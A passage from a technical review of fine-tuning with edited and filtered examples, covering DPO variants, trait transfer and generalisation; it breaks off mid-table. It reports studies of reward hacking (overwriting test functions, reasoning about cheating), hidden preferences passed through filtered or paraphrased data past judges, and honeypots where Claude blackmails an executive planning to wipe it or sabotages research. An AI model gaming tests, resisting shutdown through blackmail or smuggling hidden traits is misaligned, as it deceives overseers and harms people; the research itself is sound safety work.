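| Revision of Llama's answer | 0.55 | 5.05 | 0.65 | 2.70 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Better of two Llama samples | 4.00 | 5.20 | 0.65 | 4.20 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
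| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | −5.00 | −3.10 | 2.45 | 5.05 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The same model wrote the preferred answers in the top and bottom rows, so the large difference between them supports using revisions. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, SFT worked better than DPO and APO-zero, probably because those two methods also trained the model on differences in style and content unrelated to quality.

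APO-zero's advantage over DPO on revisions is less certain. It shrinks from seven points in the June version to less than one in the August version, and each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints. The two June figures of 0.65 for SFT also have identical averages and standard deviations, so one may be a copying error.

These revisions changed more of the text than the canal correction did. Revision and original shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two independent samples from Llama. On held-out pairs, training narrowed the gap in probability between original and revision, but the trained model still gave the original a higher probability. This is possible because the loss measures how much the gap has changed since the start of training.

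### Surgical Post-Training

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, applied pairs to mathematics. They collected wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct the faulty steps while keeping the model's style. They discarded corrections with wrong final answers, then measured how much of each remaining one was new:

$$R = 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(y^-, y^+)|}{|y^+|}$$

LCS is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dropping pairs with $R$ above 0.6 left about 4,000 pairs. The canal correction would score only 0.05, so a limit of 0.6 still allows substantial rewrites.

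SFT on the corrections alone made the original wrong solutions more likely too, because the two share so much text. DPO lowered the probability of the wrong solutions sharply, but the corrections stopped gaining in the later stages of training. Lin and Han therefore used a binary cross-entropy loss (BCE), which judges each text separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r(y^-)\big)$$

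In the worked case, where the rewards had reached −0.3 for the edit and −2 for the original, DPO's push on each text has fallen from 0.5 to 0.15 (before multiplying by $\beta$). With BCE, the push on the edit has grown to 0.57 and the push against the original has dropped to 0.12, so training now mostly raises the edit's probability back up. But because the two pushes differ, they no longer cancel on the shared opening.

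Lin and Han's preferred version, binary classifier optimisation (BCO), subtracts a running average $\delta$ of all the rewards from each reward before applying $\sigma$. This keeps the loss from flattening out as rewards rise. But if every pair moved as in the worked case, $\delta$ would fall to −1.15, both pushes would be 0.30, and BCO would again reward only the gap. That evidently didn't happen in their training, where corrections ended with higher rewards under BCO than under BCE.

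The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B. In "Connect Four", the model must list the winning moves in a board position. "Reward-SFT" uses only the first term of the BCE loss.

| Training | Six maths tests | GPQA Diamond | Connect Four | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 48.9 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on Gemini's own solutions | 41.0 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 79.6 |
| SFT on corrections | 50.5 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
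| Reward-SFT on corrections | 45.3 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO on pairs | 46.9 | 48.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| BCE on pairs | 51.5 | 49.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| BCO on pairs | 52.1 | 46.8 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

DPO preserved the model's existing abilities but barely improved its mathematics. SFT on the corrections improved mathematics nearly as much as the binary losses did, but lowered instruction following (IFEval) by three points. The error bars cover repeated sampling from a trained model, not repeated training, so the 1.6-point gap between SFT and BCO in mathematics might not appear if the models were trained again. BCO raised the average score across all nine tests by about six points, but nearly half of that gain came from Connect Four. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on corrections lowered IFEval by five points and BCO lowered it by 0.4, while both improved mathematics only slightly.

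Lin and Han attribute the better retention to how the reward enters the loss. For Reward-SFT, the push on a correction is $\beta(1 - \sigma(r))$ times the SFT push, so it fades once the correction is much more likely than it was at the start. Reward-SFT doesn't train on the wrong solutions, yet it retained instruction following about as well as DPO did, so pushing down mistakes doesn't explain the retention. But the contrast with SFT is weaker than Lin and Han suggest. They describe SFT's pressure as constant, but its push on a token also shrinks as the token becomes more likely, falling to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. They also trained the SFT models at five times the learning rate they used for the binary losses, which could explain some of the forgetting.

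A fading push doesn't protect the model under every setting. Deshmukh and colleagues ran Surgical Post-Training to compare it with their own method. After only about one pass over the hard problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from about 97% to 22% on other GSM8K problems and from 62% to 26% on MATH. Their learning rate was apparently ten times Lin and Han's.

### Six losses on the same kind of corrections

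Deshmukh and colleagues compared six losses under matched conditions, using Qwen3-8B and the 122 GSM8K problems from their edit-size experiment. They refreshed the corrections as the model changed. "Own answers" means an added SFT term on the problems the model solved without help. The table gives percentage accuracy with standard errors over three training runs.

| Loss | Hard problems | Share of best | Other problems |
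|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on changed tokens, plus own answers | 60.1 ± 0.5 | 1.00 | 93.8 ± 0.2 |
| DPO on whole texts, plus own answers | 55.2 ± 2.2 | 0.92 | 91.1 ± 1.4 |
| SFT on corrections, plus own answers | 48.4 ± 7.8 | 0.81 | 87.7 ± 5.4 |
| DPO on whole texts | 47.0 ± 2.6 | 0.78 | 90.2 ± 0.2 |
| DPO on changed tokens | 44.0 ± 1.5 | 0.73 | 92.0 ± 1.4 |
| SFT on own answers only | 9.6 ± 1.1 | 0.16 | 94.4 ± 0.2 |

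Limiting DPO to the changed tokens helped only when combined with the SFT term, which added 16 points to that version and 8 to the version without the limit. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that a contrast over a handful of tokens does little to raise the absolute probability of correct text, so it gains more from a term that does. The model could not have learned the task from its own answers alone, since it succeeded on only about 6% of attempts.

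SFT on the corrections had the same added term, so the fair comparison is with the top two rows. It is nearly 12 points below the best, but that difference is only one and a half standard errors. The stronger evidence against it is that its results varied so much between runs, though three runs are too few to measure that variation well.

The difference between contrastive training and SFT nearly disappeared with more data. In the two-pass experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, training on fixed corrections with the contrast limited to changed tokens averaged 55.7%, while SFT on the same 4,265 corrections and 3,675 of the model's own correct answers averaged 54.5%. But on the harder MATH problems, contrastive training scored 3.9 points higher, with a standard error of 1.4. Each figure comes from one training run.

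### When a pair is worth the trouble

An edit is better used as a pair when the model often makes the mistake and the editor fixed it while changing little else. The canal correction qualifies, since the model starts the clause with "British" half the time. The case for pairs is stronger when there are few corrections, because SFT was least reliable then. The developer should add an SFT term or use a loss that scores each text separately, because models learned little from plain DPO in two of these studies.

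The developer should also record the log-probabilities of edits and originals separately on held-out pairs, because the gap between them doesn't show whether both are falling. If the edits become less likely, samples from the model will show what has replaced them. The change is harmless if the model now writes another accurate sentence about Lesseps, but not if it names a different wrong builder.

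Plain SFT is enough when the set of corrections is large and varied, the model sees each one only once or twice, and the learning rate is modest. It is also safer when the editor has rewritten nearly everything, because a contrastive loss would train the model on every difference between the two texts. If the original was accurate and the editor only added a detail, the original contains no mistake for a contrastive loss to make less likely.

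## Traits that survive filtering and editing

Editors can correct only what they notice. Suppose the canal model credits British engineers because it tends to tell all history from Britain's side. The editor changes the clause to credit Lesseps, but the rest of the answer may still judge the canal by the length of the voyage from London. The model wrote the remaining 190 tokens itself, so training on them changes little on average, and the slant stays. If the answer came from another model, or from the same model under a different prompt, training can give the trained model a slant it didn't have before.

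Whether traits survive filtering and editing matters more if much of a model's character comes from SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared the production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. Both versions scored similarly on tests of cheating, refusal and other safety-relevant behaviour. The researchers don't claim this for other model families, but where it holds, cleaning the SFT data looks like the obvious way to remove a bad trait.

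### Removing the examples that seem responsible

In 2026, researchers tried this on OLMo 3 7B. They took a checkpoint that had finished pretraining and mid-training, a stage rich in mathematics, code and reasoning, and trained it on 25,000 examples from OLMo's own SFT data. To save money, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. They then picked behaviours that were more common after SFT, such as telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, using bold type and refusing requests.

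For each behaviour, the researchers used four methods to score all 25,000 examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it. One method estimated influence from gradients, two used the model's internal activations, and the fourth had another model read and rate each example. The researchers then removed the top-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained from the same checkpoint, and compared the result with removing the same number of examples at random. Targeted removal generally did no better than random removal, whichever method chose the examples, with refusal as the main exception.

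The methods did work on a control where the cause of the bad behaviour was known. Training on risky financial advice produces emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour well outside the subject of the training data. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, and each method then removed half of the mixture.

| Selection method | Risky examples removed, of 6,000 | Misaligned answers after retraining |
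|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0% |

So the failure on ordinary behaviours isn't simply a fault in the methods. But the control was much easier, because all the harmful examples shared a topic and made up half the data. Success there doesn't prove that the judge could find a weak cause scattered across thousands of unrelated answers.

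Filtering may have failed because no particular examples taught these behaviours. Many of them also appeared when the researchers trained only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems. In another test, the researchers cut off the finished model's answers just before a behaviour began and had the earlier checkpoint continue. It mostly produced the behaviour too, which suggests that SFT had drawn out habits the model already had. SFT seemed to have taught only two of the behaviours, refusal and validating feelings. Refusal also returned when the researchers added the highest-scoring refusal examples to the coding data. But validating feelings was still hard to remove, so earlier habits can't be the whole explanation.

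The researchers also removed every bold marker from the training text, but the trained model used bold in as many answers as before. This result is less certain than the others. In a quick replication done with help from Anthropic's Claude, a reader found that removing bold from the right data did reduce the model's use of it, but that removing it from the coding examples alone was not enough. The reader also found that the starting checkpoint used bold in 69% of answers when given the usual chat formatting, compared with 29% in the original experiment. If the higher figure is right, much less of the habit could have come from SFT.

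### Honest solutions with suspicious reasoning

A filter that checks the end of a completion can miss what comes before it. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which is a form of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly). The model hacked 28% of the time when its system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, told it to pass the tests even by such means.

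The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem under that instruction, kept only the honest ones, and checked those with a judge model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model to give the same solutions without the instruction, a form of context distillation with a filter. The trained model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell when they trained on honest solutions with the instruction left in place.

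One problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 from the numbers 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model identified that the test was wrong and considered adding a condition to pass it, but then wrote the correct function. The filter rightly passed the code, but the training text still included the plan to cheat.

A hypothetical example shows how that could raise hacking. Suppose that with the instruction, half of the completions discuss passing the tests, and half of those end in a hack. The filter removes the hacks, which are 25% of the total, and a third of the remaining completions discuss the tests. Without the instruction, the model discusses the tests 10% of the time and hacks 5% of the time. Training on the filtered completions pushes the 10% towards 33%. If half of those discussions still ended in a hack, the hacking rate would reach about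 17%. But the same examples also teach the model to end such discussions honestly, which reduces hacking. For a model that already discusses the tests often, this reduction should outweigh the increase.

Results on other OpenAI models fit that account. Training on GPT-4o-mini's filtered solutions increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often before training. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

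Several readers thought the result less surprising than it first looked, because the "perfect labels" covered only the final answers, while the model also learned from the reasoning. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. The researchers largely agreed that the effect came through the reasoning. They also agreed that training on the code alone, or on rewritten reasoning, would be a good way to test this, but they hadn't tried either.

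### Subliminal learning

Traits can also pass from one model to another through text that has nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed any output that wasn't a properly formatted sequence. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that this filter removed between 23% and 38% of the data. A student model trained on the rest named owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

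The cancellation derived earlier helps explain this. If the unprompted student had written the numbers itself, the average update would be zero. But the teacher's instruction to love owls slightly changes its probabilities, even for digits. Suppose that at some position the teacher writes "7" 12% of the time and the student 10%. No single sequence would look odd, but over 10,000 samples the difference is more than six times what chance would typically produce.

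That still leaves the question of why learning those digits should affect owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activations. They average the difference that the instruction makes over many prompts $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

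Here $h$ is the activation vector, and the two $s$ terms are the system prompts with and without the trait. Adding this vector to an untrained model largely reproduces the instruction's effect. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's activations in nearly the same direction, because that is an efficient way to match the numbers. In the same model, that direction also represents owls. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost entirely prevented the trait from passing to the student.

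The direction has other effects in a different model, so the numbers are no longer associated with owls. Vectors from OLMo 3 made Qwen's number sequences harder to predict. This explains why Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also treats this limit as established.

The practical importance of subliminal learning is less clear. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect rises and then falls as LoRA rank, which sets the number of LoRA weights, increases. The effect vanishes when training updates the whole model. A student taught to like wolves mentioned them in 50% of answers at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. At rank 32, the figure fell to 13% when the researchers removed the system prompt they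 had used in training. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. However, Cloud and colleagues also observed it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method isn't public.

When a developer trains a model on edited versions of its own completions, the model that wrote them and the model being trained usually share the same base. Traits may then carry over if a prompt or earlier training had changed the model that wrote the completions, as in the coding experiment.

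### A preference that survives paraphrasing

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) transferred a hidden preference from one model family to another. They instructed Google's Gemma 3 to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, while answering ordinary requests briefly. They discarded every answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns for the target, then every answer in which a judge model detected any favour for it in three readings. Typical remaining answers include "59°" for a temperature conversion and "A software intermediary" for the meaning of API.

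The researchers trained other models on these answers, then asked them 50 versions of a question about their favourite religion, country or leader. The table gives the percentage of responses that named the target. Models trained on answers written without the instruction almost never named it.

| Target | GPT-4.1: random 10% removed | Informed judge | All paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini: random 10% removed | Informed judge | All paraphrased |
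|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 52 |

The informed judge was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked, but flagged at most 5.8% of the answers. The same kind of judge flagged every harmful example in several older attacks. The preference survived 11 defences, though Draganov and colleagues understate the effect of paraphrasing when they call it marginal. On average, paraphrasing reduced mentions from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% for the smaller model. With 50 questions per cell, differences of about ten points could be noise, but the drops in those averages are less likely to be.

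The paraphrasing result is the most useful one for anyone who rewrites outputs. A second model reworded every completion, which should have removed most of any signal tied to Gemma's exact tokens. The informed judge had flagged a few answers for British touches such as "bin liners", which the paraphrase turned into "trash bags". Yet the preference for the United Kingdom survived paraphrasing about as well as any other. The signal probably lies in the content of the answers or their framing. Open-ended prompts, which leave the most room for both to vary, also transferred preferences far better than moderately open prompts.

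The mechanism seems to differ from that of subliminal learning. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a steering vector, the unfiltered answers contained open praise of the target, but models trained on them usually named it less than 20% of the time. The researchers found this confusing. It may be partly because they steered a smaller Gemma model than the one that generated the main dataset.

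### Three explanations

One explanation for these results is that the signal for a trait is spread thinly across the whole dataset. Each example pushes the model slightly in the same direction, so no way of ranking examples for removal helps much, and removing 10% of them removes about 10% of the signal. Subliminal learning is the clearest case. The explanation also fits the OLMo results, where targeted and random removal worked about equally well.

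Another possible explanation is that SFT selects one of the many personas the model learned from different kinds of writer in pretraining. Almost any subset of the SFT data would be enough to identify the persona, and the model would then adopt that persona's other habits too. That would explain how training on coding problems could lead OLMo to present both sides of political questions.

The third is that the filter missed readable meaning. The reasoning about faulty tests is an obvious case. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. It describes using automated search to build 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that each change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers picked the right side effect in 63% of trials and a frontier model in 86%, where guessing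 would give 50%. So text that looks harmless to an expert may contain readable clues. However, these datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary data have such effects.

The experiment that best separates the explanations replaces answers instead of removing them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, studied three traits of Gemini models: expressing distress when users keep telling them they are wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, changing only who wrote the answers. The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely disappeared with OLMo's original answers or answers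 by two other companies' models. Distress fell with the switch to OLMo's prompts, regardless of who wrote the answers.

The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered for each trait. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, these were the 540 where either answer involved role-play.

| Answers on the key prompts | Answers on all other prompts | Trait after training |
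|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo's original data | Present |
| OLMo's original data | Gemini | Absent |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini | Present |

Replacing 5% to 7% of the answers removed the trait, whereas if thin traces were the full explanation, it should have weakened by only about that much. The two Gemini models also start from different weights, which counts against subliminal learning. Dropping the key answers worked less well than replacing them, which suggests that the missed meaning was not only in those answers. The three traits also responded differently, which counts against a single general Gemini persona.

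Milder signs of the trait in the other answers, a narrower persona, or some combination of the two could explain why the trait survives after the key prompts are removed. Google DeepMind doesn't say which. In a further test, the researchers replaced random shares of the data, and date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. They read this as mild evidence for persona selection, though a faint signal in every answer would produce the same curve.

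OLMo's answers to prompts about dates presumably show a model accepting the date, so swapping them in directly teaches the opposite of the trait. If the trait then disappears, that doesn't prove that the Gemini answers on those prompts were its only source. The swap is still useful to a developer, because a replacement specifies the behaviour on that kind of prompt, while deleting an example leaves it to whatever the model infers from the rest. If the canal model slants its history towards Britain, rewriting a few hundred answers from a less partial point of view, preferably using a model without the slant, will probably reduce the slant more than deleting the most slanted answers.

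### Screening during reinforcement learning

Filtering works much better when the unwanted behaviour is new, easy to recognise and caught as it arises. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on LeetCode programming problems and deliberately included a flaw in the scoring. The scoring program called a function, `run_tests()`, which the model could replace with a version that always passed. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of attempts. After 200 updates, it gained credit this way in about 79% of its answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests.

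Both remedies worked when the monitor was perfectly accurate. Penalising each hack kept the hacking rate near zero, and screening, which discards hacks before the update, kept it to 0.9%. The models also learned to program slightly better than one trained without the flaw. These conditions differ from those in the OLMo experiment in three ways that probably matter: the hack was rare at the start, a program could identify it exactly, and the screen acted on fresh samples throughout training.

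A weaker version of the trait survived even here. Under perfect screening, the model increasingly wrote its own test function alongside correct solutions, because those solutions passed the screen. This resembles the honest code with suspicious reasoning. A penalty worked better because it discourages the behaviour, whereas screening only withholds the reward.

Less accurate monitors gave mixed results. With one that was right 90% of the time, one of the penalty runs ended with extensive hacking, and the rewards show why. A correct solution earned 3.5 points, and an honest failure in the right format earned 0.5. A hack earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if caught, so its expected reward was

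$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

On problems the model couldn't solve, hacking still scored higher on average than failing honestly. Raising the penalty so that a caught hack scores −0.5 lowers the average score for hacking to −0.1, but it also punishes innocent solutions more heavily when the monitor is wrong. With a judge model that was right only about half the time, two of three screening runs ended in hacking.

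A judge can also pass on its own traits. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, report that a judge's preference can reach the trained model through its scores alone. They detected no transfer from a judge with the same preference built on a different model, which is a reason to choose a judge from another model family.

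## How far edited examples generalise

Hidden traits can spread far beyond the text that carried them, but the change an editor wanted often appears only on prompts similar to those in training. Suppose the canal model names Lesseps after training on the correction. Its developer would also want it to get the Panama Canal right and to stop making firm claims about engineers it knows little about. This section examines the claim that edited examples change a model's behaviour on prompts like those in training but don't change its underlying disposition, meaning a tendency that holds across situations, including ones unlike the training data.

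An edit can aim to teach knowledge or a skill as well as a disposition. Naming Lesseps takes knowledge, working out that four years was too short to dig such a canal takes skill, and being unwilling to state a guess as fact is a disposition. The evidence on how far edits generalise differs a good deal among the three.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts with answers, all in the style of a helpful assistant. Raters then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of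 cases, and tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples.

So few examples can hardly have taught the model much it didn't already know, but success with a little data doesn't prove that more data, or data of another kind, would teach nothing deeper. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that such studies show only that superficial methods work to some degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Supporters of the hypothesis therefore offered different kinds of evidence, such as training on few examples, changing few parameters or only writing a good prompt, and critics exploited the same vagueness.

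A small safety test in *LIMA* suggests why dispositions might be harder to teach than formats. Thirteen of the 1,000 training prompts were harmful in some way, and their answers refused at least part of the request and explained why. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the intent was implicit. Ten prompts is a very small sample, but we would expect this pattern if the model had learned what harmful requests usually look like rather than learned to avoid doing harm.

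### Knowledge

Imitating a stronger model is the most extreme form of editing, because the developer replaces the whole completion. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the trained models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

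The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the trained model 81%, close to the 83% agreement between two samples from ChatGPT. The trained model used an authoritative tone in 98% of its answers, up from 57%. In one example, the imitation answered a question about two reinforcement learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

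The next table gives percentage accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%. The targeted set was about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the benchmark's style.

| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT's answers | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

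The targeted set probably contained few of the test answers, so most of its benefit must have come from drawing out facts the models already had. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract its own knowledge. The drop in the middle row is weaker evidence, because the benchmark required an exact match and a correct answer in a chatty sentence would have lost marks. The results also come from small 2023 models trained for a single pass.

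SFT can add facts, but it adds unfamiliar ones slowly and at some risk to what the model already knew. How well a model learns facts also depends on the form of the text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues compared two forms of text for teaching Claude the contents of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. They wrote documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then turned each one into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats.

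The researchers suggest that a model tends to learn new facts from documents because it learned most of its existing ones that way. A chat containing an unfamiliar fact may instead teach it that the assistant makes things up on that subject. A corrected chat answer mostly teaches the model what to write after that one question. If the researchers are right, a developer who wants the canal model to learn about Lesseps should also train it on a few varied passages about his work.

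### Skill

Researchers have debated whether models trained on a skill with SFT merely memorise the examples, while those trained with reinforcement learning generalise. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces many of SFT's failures to generalise to the training data. It finds that ordinary SFT generalises well if the prompts are varied and the targets include the reasoning as well as the answer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that the length of training matters too. When they trained models on long worked solutions, performance in other domains fell at first, then recovered and improved, so a developer who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that the skill didn't transfer.

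Longer training doesn't always help, however. Ren and colleagues also found that low-quality solutions hurt generalisation broadly, and that the starting model had to be capable enough. In Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments, repeated passes over a small fixed set of corrections caused heavy forgetting, and refreshing the corrections brought only modest gains on unseen hard problems. Ren and colleagues' models also became less safe as their reasoning improved, so a skill can transfer to new subjects while a disposition the developer wanted to keep gets worse.

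Targets don't have to be correct to teach a skill. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a result that training on incorrect reasoning can improve performance outside the training domain. This agrees with the earlier finding that solutions with wrong answers taught almost as much as intact ones, provided the steps stayed in order. The model seems to learn a way of working through problems that carries over to new ones.

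Models also learn a way of working more easily than the judgement it depends on. When Yakovleva and colleagues trained a model to review its drafts, it reviewed almost every draft but flagged few of the faulty ones. A canal model could likewise learn to write "let me check the dates" before every answer and still accept the four years.

### Filtering for good conduct

The most detailed evidence on dispositions comes from *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues were trying to stop Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, from misbehaving in honeypots, their term for staged scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model handles email and learns that an executive plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across the three, Claude took the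 unethical option 22% of the time.

The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and sampled Claude's responses. A judge model removed the cases where Claude gave in to the temptation, leaving about 10,000 transcripts with 30 million tokens. Although every transcript showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test, SFT on them only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the model that scored responses in Claude's reinforcement learning was even less effective.

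The mathematics of filtering makes this less surprising. If Claude misbehaved as often in the training scenarios as in the tests, the filter kept 78% of the samples, which shifts the distribution by only $-\log 0.78$, or 0.25 nats, over transcripts averaging 3,000 tokens. Most of the remaining text was what Claude would have written anyway. Even so, a model that fit the filtered data exactly would not have misbehaved in the training scenarios, so either Claude fit the data imperfectly or what it learned didn't generalise to the tests.

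Kutasov and colleagues then tried context distillation. The best of their added instructions told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They applied the same filter, so the assistant still refused the bait, but it wrote more about why. In one transcript, it reasoned that changing performance data would falsify a record, and planned to tell people that the measure was unfair. Misconduct fell to about 3%.

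The added instruction probably changed much more of the text than the filter did, so some of the improvement may be due to a stronger training signal rather than to the reasons themselves. The improvement wasn't due to a larger dataset, because results were similar when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 transcripts.

### Rewriting in the reasons

If a model is trained on honeypots, low scores on honeypots don't show that its disposition has changed. Kutasov and colleagues found that this training didn't reduce misconduct in an automated assessment covering a broader range of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios before release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the honeypot test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. A developer who trains on scenarios like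 those in a test can therefore no longer rely on that test to detect the problem.

The result was different for a second dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defences disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

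To write these answers, Claude first responded with part of the constitution in its instructions. A new instance of Claude then read the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section better. The table shows average misconduct on the honeypots.

| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good conduct | 15% |
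| Honeypots, sampled with an added instruction | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on a honeypot set 28 times as large, even though the advice data contained no scenario in which the assistant itself was tempted. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misconduct on the broader assessment. So edited examples can change behaviour on prompts very different from those in training.

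Nearly all of this benefit depended on rewriting the responses. Without it, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training, even though Claude had the constitution in view when it wrote the first version. Sampling with an added instruction was enough when the training scenarios resembled the test, but not when the lesson had to carry over from advice to action. (The advice set was also only a tenth the size of the smaller honeypot set, which may account for part of this difference.)

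Claude therefore learned little from answers selected for good behaviour and much more from answers rewritten to include the reasons for it. The filter for honest code had the same weakness as selection, since it checked what the model did but not its reasoning. However, a rewrite guided by the constitution could also have changed what the answers recommended. The ablation compares two whole versions of the answers, so it can't separate the effect of better reasons from the effect of better advice.

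Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's expectations about AI systems in general. They had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the assistant in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggested that its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, had taught it to behave well as Claude in that setting, and that elsewhere it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In another set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this material targeted blackmail.

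Even then, the model answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The model had learned what Claude's values were supposed to be without fully adopting them.

All of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The experiments used only Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training. They also don't report how the rewritten answers affected Claude's other abilities. That matters because rewriting a whole answer is a large edit, although the new text probably had low surprisal because Claude wrote it.

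### Stated rules and reasons in smaller models

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the idea independently, starting with a behaviour simple enough for a program to check. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 arithmetic and algebra problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it about other topics, such as gifts and technical faults. In some versions, every training answer began with the same sentence.

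| Opening sentence in training | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
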